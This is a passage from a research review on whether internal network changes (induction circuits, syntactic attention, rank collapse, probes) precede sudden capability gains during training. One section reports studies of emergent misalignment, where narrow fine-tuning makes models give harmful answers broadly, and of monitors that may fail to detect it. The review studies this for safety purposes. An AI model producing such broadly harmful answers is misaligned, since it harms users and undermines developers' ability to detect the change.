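The outputs changed during the plateau too. The network soon learned to copy the first number and began to repeat itself. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its output symbols were the same as the next one. The activations at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). Both the repetition and the similarity declined as attention improved, before the loss dropped. Counting repeated symbols would therefore have revealed a change without access to the network's internals.

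Interventions suggest that slow learning of attention causes the plateau. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the right positions by ten from the start of training, the network learned faster. When they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau lasted longer. They also copied the attention weights and embeddings (the initial representations of the symbols) from a trained network, froze them and trained the remaining layers from scratch. This removed the plateau almost entirely, whereas copying the other trained layers did not. Like Gomezjurado's encoder swaps, this experiment identifies what slows learning but can't show how good the attention was halfway through the plateau.

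Large language models also go through a phase in which their activations become nearly parallel. In four Pythia models, the average similarity between activations started between 0.4 and 0.65 and passed 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. This phase comes at the very start of pretraining, and Gopalani and Hu didn't connect it to the onset of any particular skill.

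The loss depends on both whether a network responds to the right features and how strongly it responds, and these can change separately. In *Awakening of the Buddha*, Kumar (2026) trained two-layer networks on targets that depend on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. Kumar measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the directions that most affect the network's output match those that determine the target. For one target with two relevant directions, the average over 50 starts rose from 0.028 to 0.986 within 200 updates. The loss, calculated over the whole distribution of inputs, stayed near its starting value of 1 because the network's output was still too weak to affect it, much like the product s early in the two-weight model.

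Kumar then tested whether the features were useful by fitting a new last layer to them at every checkpoint, with the same limit on the size of its weights each time. The refitted network's error fell from 0.829 to 0.455 over the same 200 updates. Training had improved the features a good deal while the loss was flat, though more than half the error remained. The original network couldn't yet make these better predictions because its own last layer was different.

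Kumar also proves that this separation occurs for a certain family of targets and that the network's loss later falls. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and exact gradients rather than estimates from batches, and it may require exponentially small starting weights. It doesn't cover the target in the example above.

In another paper, *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026), Kumar switched a plateau on and off. The experiments used an idealised form of Muon, an optimiser whose steps don't shrink as the slope of the loss flattens. Near a minimum, the network overshoots in one direction and then the other, so the loss alternates between two values and its average stays level. The weights still move, and the features can keep improving.

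Kumar trained networks of 4 to 24 layers and froze every layer after the first. In almost all runs, the average loss stayed within 5% of its earlier level, while the match between the first layer's features and the worst-matched target direction rose by 0.38 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 8-layer networks, freezing the later layers at step 500 caused a plateau, and unfreezing them ended it.

Here the first layer improved while the layers that had to use its output could not adapt. Chou and colleagues found the reverse in grokking, where the readout adapted quickly and the encoder lagged behind. Frozen layers alone don't produce this plateau, since the loss fell when ordinary gradient descent or Adam, a widely used optimiser, trained the first layer. In the deep networks, the approximation that Muon uses in practice also disrupted the combination of flat loss and improving features. Kumar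 has only limited results for transformers.

### Phase transitions and critical slowing down

Researchers often compare sudden gains to phase transitions, such as the freezing of water. Physicists track a phase transition with an order parameter, a number that is near zero in one phase and clearly above zero in the other, such as the overall magnetisation of a magnet. The product s, the share of attention on the right positions and the match with the target's directions can all serve as order parameters. But a rise in an order parameter isn't enough to make a change a phase transition, and the logistic curve of the two-weight network is smooth throughout.

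The end of a plateau often looks more like an escape from a saddle point. At a saddle, the loss is level, but it slopes down in some directions further out, like the ground at a mountain pass. In the two-weight network, the point where both weights are zero is a saddle, and training starts close to it. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) shows that with more than two layers the loss is much flatter around this point, which is why the four-layer network took so long to leave it. A network that learns several patterns may pass from one saddle to the next, with a plateau at each.

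A bifurcation, by contrast, occurs when a small change in conditions alters which states a system can settle into. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes a harvested population. As harvesting slowly increases, the population remains fairly stable until, at some rate, its healthy state ceases to exist and it collapses. Before that point, the tendency to return to the healthy state weakens, so the population takes longer to recover from each disturbance, an effect called critical slowing down.

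Slower recovery also makes the fluctuations larger. Let y be the population's distance from its equilibrium at one measurement. By the next measurement, a fraction α of that distance remains, and a new random shock has arrived:

next y = αy + shock

Here α is also the lag-one correlation, the correlation between one measurement and the next. The shocks are independent of what came before, so the variances add. If the shocks have variance σ² and the variance of y has settled at V, then

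V = α²V + σ²

V = σ² / (1 − α²)

The fluctuations have 1.33 times the variance of the shocks when the correlation is 0.5, and about 10.3 times when it is 0.95, because the effects of many past shocks pile up. Scheffer and colleagues found that heavier harvesting in a simulated population raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.90 and the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091.

These signals can fail even in ecology. Scheffer and colleagues point out that an external shock can cause a collapse without the system gradually approaching a threshold. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) adds that variance doesn't always rise before a bifurcation. Variance and correlation can also rise for unrelated reasons, according to *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025).

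Neural network training departs from the theory at a more basic level, because the derivation assumes that the system returns to an equilibrium, and a network near a saddle has no such equilibrium. If something nudges s upwards early in the two-weight run, the disturbance grows along with s. In the equation above, α would be greater than 1, and the variance would never settle. The relative growth rate of s also stays close to 2 for the whole plateau, so nothing slows down as the drop approaches.

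The theory also requires conditions to change slowly. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* explains that variance and correlation rise as predicted only if recovery weakens much more slowly than the system settles. In training, the loss landscape usually stays the same while the network moves through it, but the learning rate often changes. Many training schedules raise it at first and lower it later. Corlouer and colleagues found that the noise in their linear networks was proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size. Doubling the learning rate would therefore double the variance of that noise, whether or not the network was about to gain a new skill.

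Corlouer and colleagues also found that this noise changes during training. In a two-layer network trained on error-free labels, the noise affecting a pattern peaks when the network has learned half of it. They correctly describe this peak as a predictor of when the network will have fully learned the pattern, but by the halfway point the loss in the two-weight model has already fallen by 75%, so the peak comes too late to warn of the drop. The noise does grow during the plateau, but because the pattern is getting stronger, not because recovery is slowing.

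The model of Gning and Dohmatob has a real bifurcation, but it depends on weight decay, not training time. Below a threshold, training can reach a solution that uses the informative input, while above it every run ends up ignoring that input and does no better than chance on unseen examples. Their equations imply critical slowing down here too, because the useful product grows more slowly as weight decay approaches the threshold. Weight decay is fixed within a run, so researchers can see this slowing only by comparing runs with different settings.

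## Attention circuits that form before a language model gains a skill

In the small transformers that Gopalani and Hu studied, the loss stayed high until the attention heads had learned which positions to attend to. Attention also drives one of the earliest sudden changes in ordinary language models, when a circuit that continues repeated sequences, called the induction circuit, appears. Researchers at Anthropic first described this circuit in 2021. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then followed it through training in 34 transformers.

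### How the induction circuit copies

Suppose a text reads A B C A B. To predict C next, the model has to find the token that came after the earlier B. At first, the activations at C's position represent only C and its place in the text. An attention head in an early layer, called the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and adds the previous token's identity to the activations at the current position. The activations at C's position then also represent that B came before C.

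An induction head in a later layer uses this addition. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position and attends most where the two match. At the last B, the induction head's query matches the key at C's position because B precedes C there. The head copies C's identity to the output, which makes C more likely to be predicted as the next token.

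Fittschen, Messner and colleagues point out in *What Survives the Reset* (2026) that no part of the circuit depends on what the tokens mean. Researchers can therefore test for it by giving a model the same random sequence twice. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention, during the second copy, from each token to the token that followed it in the first copy.

Olsson and colleagues compared this score with in-context learning, which they defined as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The advantage was below 0.15 nats (the usual unit of loss) until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump.

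The models' errors changed as expected from a copying circuit. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

This is evidence that the circuit and the behaviour appeared together, but only weak evidence of which came first. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) shows how such wide spacing can hide the order of events. In models trained on the DCLM dataset, induction circuits formed 10 to 20 times earlier, counted in tokens, than heavy attention to the first token of the text. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, both first appeared at the same checkpoint, so their order is unknown.

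To test whether the circuit causes in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that every key could include part of the previous token's key, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models, which otherwise never learn much from context, then learned to do so, and larger models learned to do so earlier. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models also eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For large models the evidence was only correlational. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning might both result from something more general, such as the network learning to combine the work of different layers.

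More recent measurements suggest that the skill lags slightly behind the attention heads, but the lag may come from how the skill is scored. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence always rose after the prefix-matching score. In the model whose curves they show, the average rank of the right token improved at about the same time as the head scores, but accuracy doesn't rise until the right token ranks first.

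*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined a broader skill, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, at eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Accuracy began to rise at about the same time and kept rising throughout training. Function-vector heads, which build a compact representation of the task, appeared only at around step 16,000. The induction heads therefore formed well before the skill reached its final level, but not clearly before it began to improve.

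### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

An early part of the circuit could still give warning if its formation determined when the rest would work. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tested this by clamping parts of the circuit, which means holding them at their correct values throughout training. Each input to the two-layer transformers contained two handwritten characters, each with a random label, and then one of the two characters again. The task was to give the repeated character's label. The networks first learned to guess between the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

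In their clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues left only one second-layer head active and supplied perfect previous-token attention from the start. The loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly, with a similar shape, so learning to attend to the previous token was not the main obstacle. When they also supplied what the first layer copies forward, the drop took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except the copying of the label to the output, the loss fell smoothly from the start.

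Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts interact: the first layer, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. A plateau arises for much the same reason as in the two-weight network, because improving one part does little for the loss while the others are weak. Which part delays the jump depends on the data. More kinds of characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. A measure that tracks only matching would therefore miss a delay caused by copying.

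Singh and colleagues also found that removing heads one at a time can miss parts of the circuit. In a network with eight heads in the second layer, accuracy was about 98% with only the strongest of those heads, and also with only the other seven. Removing any one head except the strongest had almost no visible effect, although each contributed something.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used a more abstract model, reducing a simplified two-layer transformer to 19 quantities that can change during training. Three of these make up an induction circuit, and the network learned the circuit just as well when only those three could change. Assuming that all weights start at zero, they proved that the three always emerge in the same order and that the total time this takes grows with the square of the context length (the number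 of tokens the network processes at once).

Fittschen and colleagues transplanted parts of the circuit between language models. They trained a donor model with 127 million parameters on English text, then copied selected parts of it into an otherwise randomly initialized model, which they trained on 30 million words. They scored the models by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and each figure is a share of the advantage that the complete donor gave.

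| Parts copied from the donor | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer and all six of these heads | 79% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |

Transplanting the previous-token heads helped much more than transplanting the induction heads. This is compatible with the clamping result because a transplanted head carries over what it copies as well as where it attends, and Singh and colleagues also saw faster learning when they supplied both. The first layer matters because it provides a constant signal that the previous-token heads depend on.

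A circuit that Fittschen and colleagues built by hand, without copying any of the donor's weights, did as well as the complete donor. The benefit therefore comes from the circuit itself, not from knowledge of English. These experiments measure how well a model predicts text after a fixed amount of training, not when the skill begins. In separate runs, though, most of the donor's advantage disappeared between about 15 and 30 million words of training, as ordinary models formed their own circuits.

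Training data also affects when the parts form. *Patterning* (2026) almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming by giving no weight during training to the tokens that induction would help predict. Giving those tokens extra weight made the heads form sooner. Previous-token heads responded similarly, so they are not a wholly independent first stage; the reward for completing the circuit helps to form them. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found that timing matters too, since only 500 steps of extra weight sped up the circuit's formation if the network was already beginning to learn induction.

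### Predicting the step from the training settings

Aoyama and colleagues asked whether the formation step can be calculated before training starts. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, with different batch sizes and context lengths. They dated the circuit's formation by fitting straight segments to the best prefix-matching score and taking the first bend. If B is the batch size and C the context length, the number of steps before induction heads start to form is approximately

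U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With batches of 16 texts and a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps. Increasing the batch to 128 texts reduces this to about 1,300 steps but raises the number of tokens the model has to read from about 46 million to about 170 million, because each step uses eight times as many. Model size made no significant difference. Across configurations and models of up to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Individual predictions can still have sizeable errors despite this high correlation, because the settings differ enormously in tokens per step.

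Longer contexts made the heads form earlier here, but later in the model of Muşat and colleagues. A longer context makes the right earlier token harder to find, but in ordinary text it also provides more tokens per step and more repetition. Aoyama and colleagues think these last two effects dominate in language modelling.

Repetition matters more for whether the heads form than for when. In ordinary text, a larger share of passages with repeated word pairs made the heads grow faster and stronger, but it did not significantly change when they began to form. Aoyama and colleagues then trained 60 small models on artificial text in which they controlled two quantities. Frequency is how often a token A returns after an earlier A B. Reliability is how often B then follows again. The boundary between models with and without induction heads lay at roughly

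reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If 10% of tokens are such returns, B has to follow about 37% of the time for heads to form. If only 1% are, B has to follow about 89% of the time. Below a certain reliability, more repetition doesn't help. When B followed only 10% of the time, heads never formed at any repetition frequency tested. This makes sense because the circuit helps only by predicting that earlier sequences will repeat.

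These equations give the same answer for every run of a configuration, so they can't predict differences between seeds. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with three seeds each and found little variation. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings, and they acquired induction anywhere from step 5,650 to step 7,400. To predict these differences, Howe had to measure the formation of the previous-token head in each run.

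### Syntactic attention and grammar

The clearest case of a language model forming structure before it gains a skill involves grammar. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In a phrase like "builds ugly nests", "builds" and "ugly" are both grammatically linked to "nests". During training, some attention heads come to specialise in particular links, such as the one between an adjective and its noun. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure, and measured it by inferring grammatical links from the attention weights and counting how often these joined a word to the right partner.

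For the skill itself, they used BLiMP, a test made up of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model scores if it rates the correct sentence as more probable. Chen and colleagues dated both the structure and the skill by the sharpest upward bend in the curve. If f(t) is the score at step t and Δ is a fixed interval, the bend is the step at which

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

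is largest. Unlike a threshold, this definition picks out the moment when improvement accelerates most, even if the score is still low.

The loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Grammar scores began to rise in the second part of the drop. The attention jump came before the grammar gain in all three seeds, by less than about 10,000 steps. Scores that give partial credit also changed abruptly.

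But some outward signs appeared as the structure formed. The loss began to fall steeply, and performance on other language tasks after fine-tuning improved abruptly. Someone watching only the loss would have known that something was happening as early as someone watching the attention heads, but the loss would not have indicated that grammar would come next.

Chen and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. The table gives results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks used to test the models after fine-tuning.

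| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | Grammar (BLiMP) | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training kept the structure from forming, and grammar scores never rose sharply. This supports the claim that ordinary training reaches its grammar scores through syntactic attention. It is stronger evidence than removing attention heads from a finished model, since that model may fail merely because the rest of the network has adapted to those heads.

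The experiment doesn't prove that grammar requires this structure. The suppressed models still scored 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5, so they learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. The penalty may also have done more than prevent heads from specialising. It discourages a model from attending to the words most useful for filling a gap, and a model without that information would probably do worse whatever its internal organisation.

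More structure does not mean more skill, either. Encouraging syntactic attention left the final grammar score unchanged and made the other two measures worse. Across ordinary runs with different seeds, the strength of the structure didn't correlate with the model's abilities. In the encouraged runs, grammar scores turned upward before the structure had finished growing. This suggested to Chen and colleagues that the structure only has to reach some minimum level. It might therefore indicate that grammar is about to improve, but not by how much. Its false alarm rate is unknown, because Chen and colleagues report no runs in which the structure formed but the skill didn't follow.

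The suppressed runs also learned a different strategy, which made their loss drop early, at around step 6,000. When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty well before that drop, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. The usual jump never came if they lifted it well afterwards, and lifting it during the drop produced the worst models. The same architecture and text can lead to different internal structures, so a monitor built to detect one could miss improvement that comes through another.

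### Emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

Sudden changes also occur when developers train a finished model further. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is an unwanted behaviour rather than a skill, but it raises the same question of whether an internal change comes first.

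Researchers have looked at two internal signals, the gradient norm and rotation. The gradient norm measures how steeply the loss slopes at the current weights, and so how strongly the training examples push the model to change. Many of these experiments leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. The simplest kind of adapter changes the model's activations along one direction, and rotation is how that direction turns during training.

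If v(t) is one of the adapter's vectors at step t, the rotation measure is the cosine of the angle between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t). It equals −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and 1 if it reverses direction.

Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that such signals marked a sharp transition to misalignment. Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, describes a result by Arnold and Lörch in which behaviour changed well after the gradient norm peaked, which would make the peak a precursor. Truong cites the result to support a broad theory of phase transitions and did not repeat the experiment.

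In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the pattern but did not find it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They compared adapters every 5 steps, and every 25 steps they had another model judge its answers to eight harmless questions. The gradient norm and the rotation measure both spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the rate of misaligned answers had already jumped soon after training began and did not follow the spike. In later phases, the adapter's direction kept swinging back and forth, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

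These results are evidence against a general rule that a peak in either signal warns of misalignment. They are less decisive about the original finding, because Rao and colleagues compared rotation curves from runs with the smallest adapter to misalignment scores from runs with a much larger one. The behavioural measure was also fragile. About 40 safe examples at first seemed to remove the model's misalignment permanently, but this effect largely disappeared once Rao and colleagues made the safe answers as short as the risky ones.

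A monitor could instead look for a known direction associated with misalignment. Earlier work found that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets end up with very similar directions, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an exception. Removing the direction learned from insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned, whereas removing that model's own direction made it less misaligned. A detector derived from one fine-tuning run may therefore fail on another.

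The more consistent early sign is in the outputs. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models began to write insecure code slightly before they became broadly misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) measured this gap in seven runs that became misaligned, with checkpoints every 5 steps over 40 steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by the last checkpoint before broad misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, stopping at that checkpoint would have kept at least 90% of the insecure-code skill and avoided broad misalignment. These figures exclude runs that never became misaligned, so they don't show how often a model learns the insecure-code task without becoming broadly misaligned.

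## Answers that can be read or drawn out before a model gives them

Researchers know the circuits behind only a few skills. For other skills, they can check whether the activations of a network that still answers wrongly already contain the right answer, or at least change in an informative way. They can also try to draw the answer out by altering the activations or the request. Neither approach requires knowing how the finished network does the task, but even from a positive result, researchers learn less about what the network computes than they would from its circuit.

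### Eight tasks in small transformers

Billa (2026) made the broadest search of this kind in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* and a later, retitled version. The later version covers six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each network learned eight tasks together, with new examples at every step: copying, reversing and sorting lists, comparing numbers, finding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic. In these networks, linear probes found right answers that the outputs didn't yet give.

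Billa counts a task as learned when accuracy reaches 50% at three checkpoints in a row. By that rule, the networks learned to reverse five symbols in 400 to 700 steps and to add two-digit numbers in 2,600 to 5,700. Multiplying two-digit numbers took more than 40,000 steps in the four networks that learned it.

Billa's main measure, RankMe, estimates how many dimensions the activations occupy. For each task, Billa ran 200 examples through the network and collected the activations of the last layer. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds a set of perpendicular directions that describe these activations and gives each direction a size. If pᵢ is one direction's share of the total size, then

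RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two directions with equal shares give a RankMe of exactly 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, the result is 1.38, because the second direction contributes little.

In every network, RankMe fell sharply in the first few hundred steps and then recovered. For modular arithmetic, the minimum was about 2 at all network sizes. Billa suggests this is because the task can be represented on a circle, as in the network of Nanda and colleagues, and a circle needs two dimensions. On addition, RankMe recovered to between 8 and 12 before the skill appeared, and on multiplication it passed 15. The layers nearest the output collapsed most. In one four-layer network, the minimum for modular arithmetic was 8.2 in the first layer and 1.7 in the last.

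The earlier version compared RankMe with four other measures. For the smallest network, the table gives the share of cases in which each measure changed before the skill appeared.

| Measure | What it describes | Changed first |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Dimensions the activations occupy | 86% |
| Fisher effective rank | How concentrated the gradients are | About 62% |
| Gradient covariance rank | How much gradients differ between batches | About 50% |
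| Largest Hessian eigenvalues | Curvature of the loss | 17% |
| Local learning coefficient | Effective complexity of the solution | 0% |

The simpler test in the later version is whether the RankMe minimum came before the skill's onset. On three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), the minimum came first in all 54 combinations of task, network size and seed. In a second tally, which seems to count each difficulty level separately, it came first in 89% of cases for two of the larger networks. On the easy tasks there was no gap, because the larger networks learned them during the collapse.

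The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the minimum was almost certain to come first. It falls in the same early window for every task, and the hard tasks take thousands of steps to learn. The minimum also doesn't show whether a skill will follow. The smallest network went through the collapse too, but never reached 50% on two-digit multiplication.

In the earlier version, Billa tested whether the depth of the collapse could at least predict the order in which a network learns tasks. It was right 78% of the time for pairs of hard tasks and 27% of the time for pairs of easy ones, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the order of two tasks reversed from one network size to another, it predicted the reversal only 26% of the time. Billa concludes that RankMe mostly reflects a task's difficulty, which is already clear from the task's definition.

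The lead also depends on how onset is defined. Billa tried dating onset by the log-probability of the right answer. When onset was set at a quarter of the eventual improvement, the RankMe minimum never came first in a network of any size. At half, the minimum came first in every case in the smallest network but in only 22% of cases in the network with 85 million parameters. The networks couldn't yet do the tasks at either point, but their outputs were already changing, perhaps because they were learning which symbols an answer can contain.

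The evidence from language models is more limited. In the earlier version, Billa used seven sets of prompts to track RankMe in three Pythia models. The early collapse appeared again, but it gave no consistent warning of particular skills. In the model with 160 million parameters, RankMe changed after the behaviour did, and in the model with 410 million the results were mixed. Most of the prompt sets were small, and the one for deduction had only 26.

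The later version reports a gap of about 49,000 steps on a different deduction task, in the model with 2.8 billion parameters. The gap again starts from the early collapse and appears to run from step 1,000 to step 50,000, when the model's accuracy was only 24%. Accuracy reached 50%, the threshold for the small networks, at the end of training, step 143,000. The result comes from one task in one training run, and any skill that a language model learns late would show a similar gap, so it is little evidence that the collapse warns of deduction.

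### Drawing a skill out of image generators

An intervention that produces the right output is stronger evidence of a hidden skill. Park and colleagues used interventions to get their image generators to draw small blue circles before ordinary prompts worked. To see what changed at that point, they plotted training as a path through what they call concept space.

A concept space has one axis for each concept, here colour and size. Large red, large blue and small red circles are in the training data and occupy three corners of a square. Small blue is the fourth. At each checkpoint, Park and colleagues prompted the model for small blue circles and used classifiers to check the colour and size of the circles it generated. The accuracies for colour and size are the coordinates of one point on the model's path through the space.

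The path bends on its way to the fourth corner. If the two sizes differ more noticeably than the two colours, the model first draws small red circles, the closest match in its training data, and then the path turns sharply towards small blue. Park and colleagues call the strength of such a difference the concept signal. When they increased the contrast between red and blue, the models learned colour in fewer steps.

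Interventions on the activations began to work at this sharp turn. A simpler method that changed only the request also began to work then. It exaggerated the colour, giving the model red, green and blue values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6.

In a third test, Park and colleagues replaced the part of earlier checkpoints that processes the request with the same part from the end of training. The resulting networks also produced the right pictures from about the same step. Gomezjurado's experiments lacked this kind of swap, in which everything except the inserted part comes from the early checkpoint. The early network could already draw a small blue circle once it received a usable request. It mainly still had to learn how to connect the request to that ability.

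Before the turn, no method drew out the skill in any run. The hidden skill itself appeared suddenly, which Park and colleagues contrast with grokking, where the representation improves gradually. As a warning, its appearance would have given around 2,000 steps' notice in some runs. In others it would have been a false alarm, because the model never showed the skill in response to ordinary prompts.

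The gap was larger on photographs of celebrities. The training data included no women with hats, and a model trained for two million steps never learned to produce them from an ordinary prompt, although interventions produced them from about step 500,000. Vague training labels also kept ordinary prompts from drawing out a skill the model had. When Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from half the prompts for red triangles, exaggerated requests for blue triangles worked after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

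But a tester who had asked for a stronger blue would have found the skill without looking inside the model, so whether the skill counts as hidden depends partly on how many prompts the tester tries.

The follow-up paper *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) derives similar paths from a simple two-layer network. In its equations, the error on unseen combinations can fall, rise and fall again early in training. Experiments with image generators confirmed this pattern, so a temporary loss of performance can be part of learning a new combination.

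In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew out language models' skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence, before the models showed them on their own. For each skill, they found the first Pythia checkpoint that had it and recorded where its attention heads attended. They then forced up to 16 heads in the previous checkpoint to attend to the same places. This raised the probability of the right answer most of the way to its level in the later checkpoint.

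Here the intervention supplies the missing structure, the attention patterns that the earlier model had not yet learned. It shows that the rest of the model could already use them. The patterns and the skill appeared at the same checkpoint, but checkpoints were up to 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment can't show which came first. The timing also varied widely between the ten seeds that Baherwani and colleagues tested at each size, and some of the smaller models never learned to continue the sequence.

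### Relations in two-hop questions

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, looked for early structure in a reasoning task. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The model has to find Barbara's mentor and then that person's classmate. The loss fell smoothly, but accuracy on the validation questions stayed low for many epochs (passes through the training data) before it jumped.

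Yang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to track what they call concept binding. This separate network rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Their version reserves one feature for each of the 20 relations, such as "mentor", and trains it on labelled examples to respond to that relation. The binding score is the share of cases in which the right reserved feature is the most active, which would be 5% by guessing.

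For the first relation in the question, the score was 38.4% at epoch 10 and 100% at epoch 40. The full curve shows that the score levels off near its maximum before accuracy jumps. The two checkpoints alone don't establish this order, because they lie on either side of the jump. Yang and colleagues interpret the order as a lag between when the model learns something and when its answers show it.

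The features show which relation the model is processing, which the question already names, so "knowing" is too strong a word for what was measured. A model could represent "mentor" perfectly and still fail to find the right person. Yang and colleagues also point out that the features match the relations neatly because of their labelled training, and that this match may not reflect how GPT-2 itself organises the information. The result is better evidence that relations become easier to separate before accuracy rises than that the answers are present by then.

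### Facts that models recognise but don't state

After training ends, a model can still know more than it outputs. To define this hidden knowledge precisely, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge, under a given scoring method, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

External methods score an answer using only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method scores it with a linear probe on the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

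One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were correct, so there were eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. "Volvo" outranked three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" none, so ranking the answers by probability scores 3/8. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

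Gekhman and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe did better than every external method for each model and type of question, by 40% on average. The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

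In those cases, Gekhman and colleagues had to add the correct answer to the list themselves. The experiment therefore shows that the activations help to recognise an answer, which is easier than recalling it. The practical benefit was also modest. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 generated answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and it would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them.

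*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) extends the comparison to 13 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. These two encoded 95 to 98% of the facts tested but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them when answering directly, and 11 to 12% when they could reason first. Larger Gemma 3 models were missing fewer facts, and recall failures made up a larger share of their errors.

A small hint can help separate facts a model lacks from facts it fails to recall. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), the experimenters supply only the first token of the answer, and the model has to complete it. As a control, they also try equally likely wrong first tokens, so that the hint alone can't explain a correct completion.

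These studies compare different measurements of the same finished model, so they can't show whether a fact became readable before the model could state it. They do show that an answer can be readable in a finished model without appearing in its output, so finding an answer with a probe doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to give it.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning skill

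Further training can close part of this gap. In reinforcement learning with automatic checking, a model attempts many problems, a program marks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that this improved factual recall without adding new facts, by reinforcing correct answers that the model already gave, but rarely.

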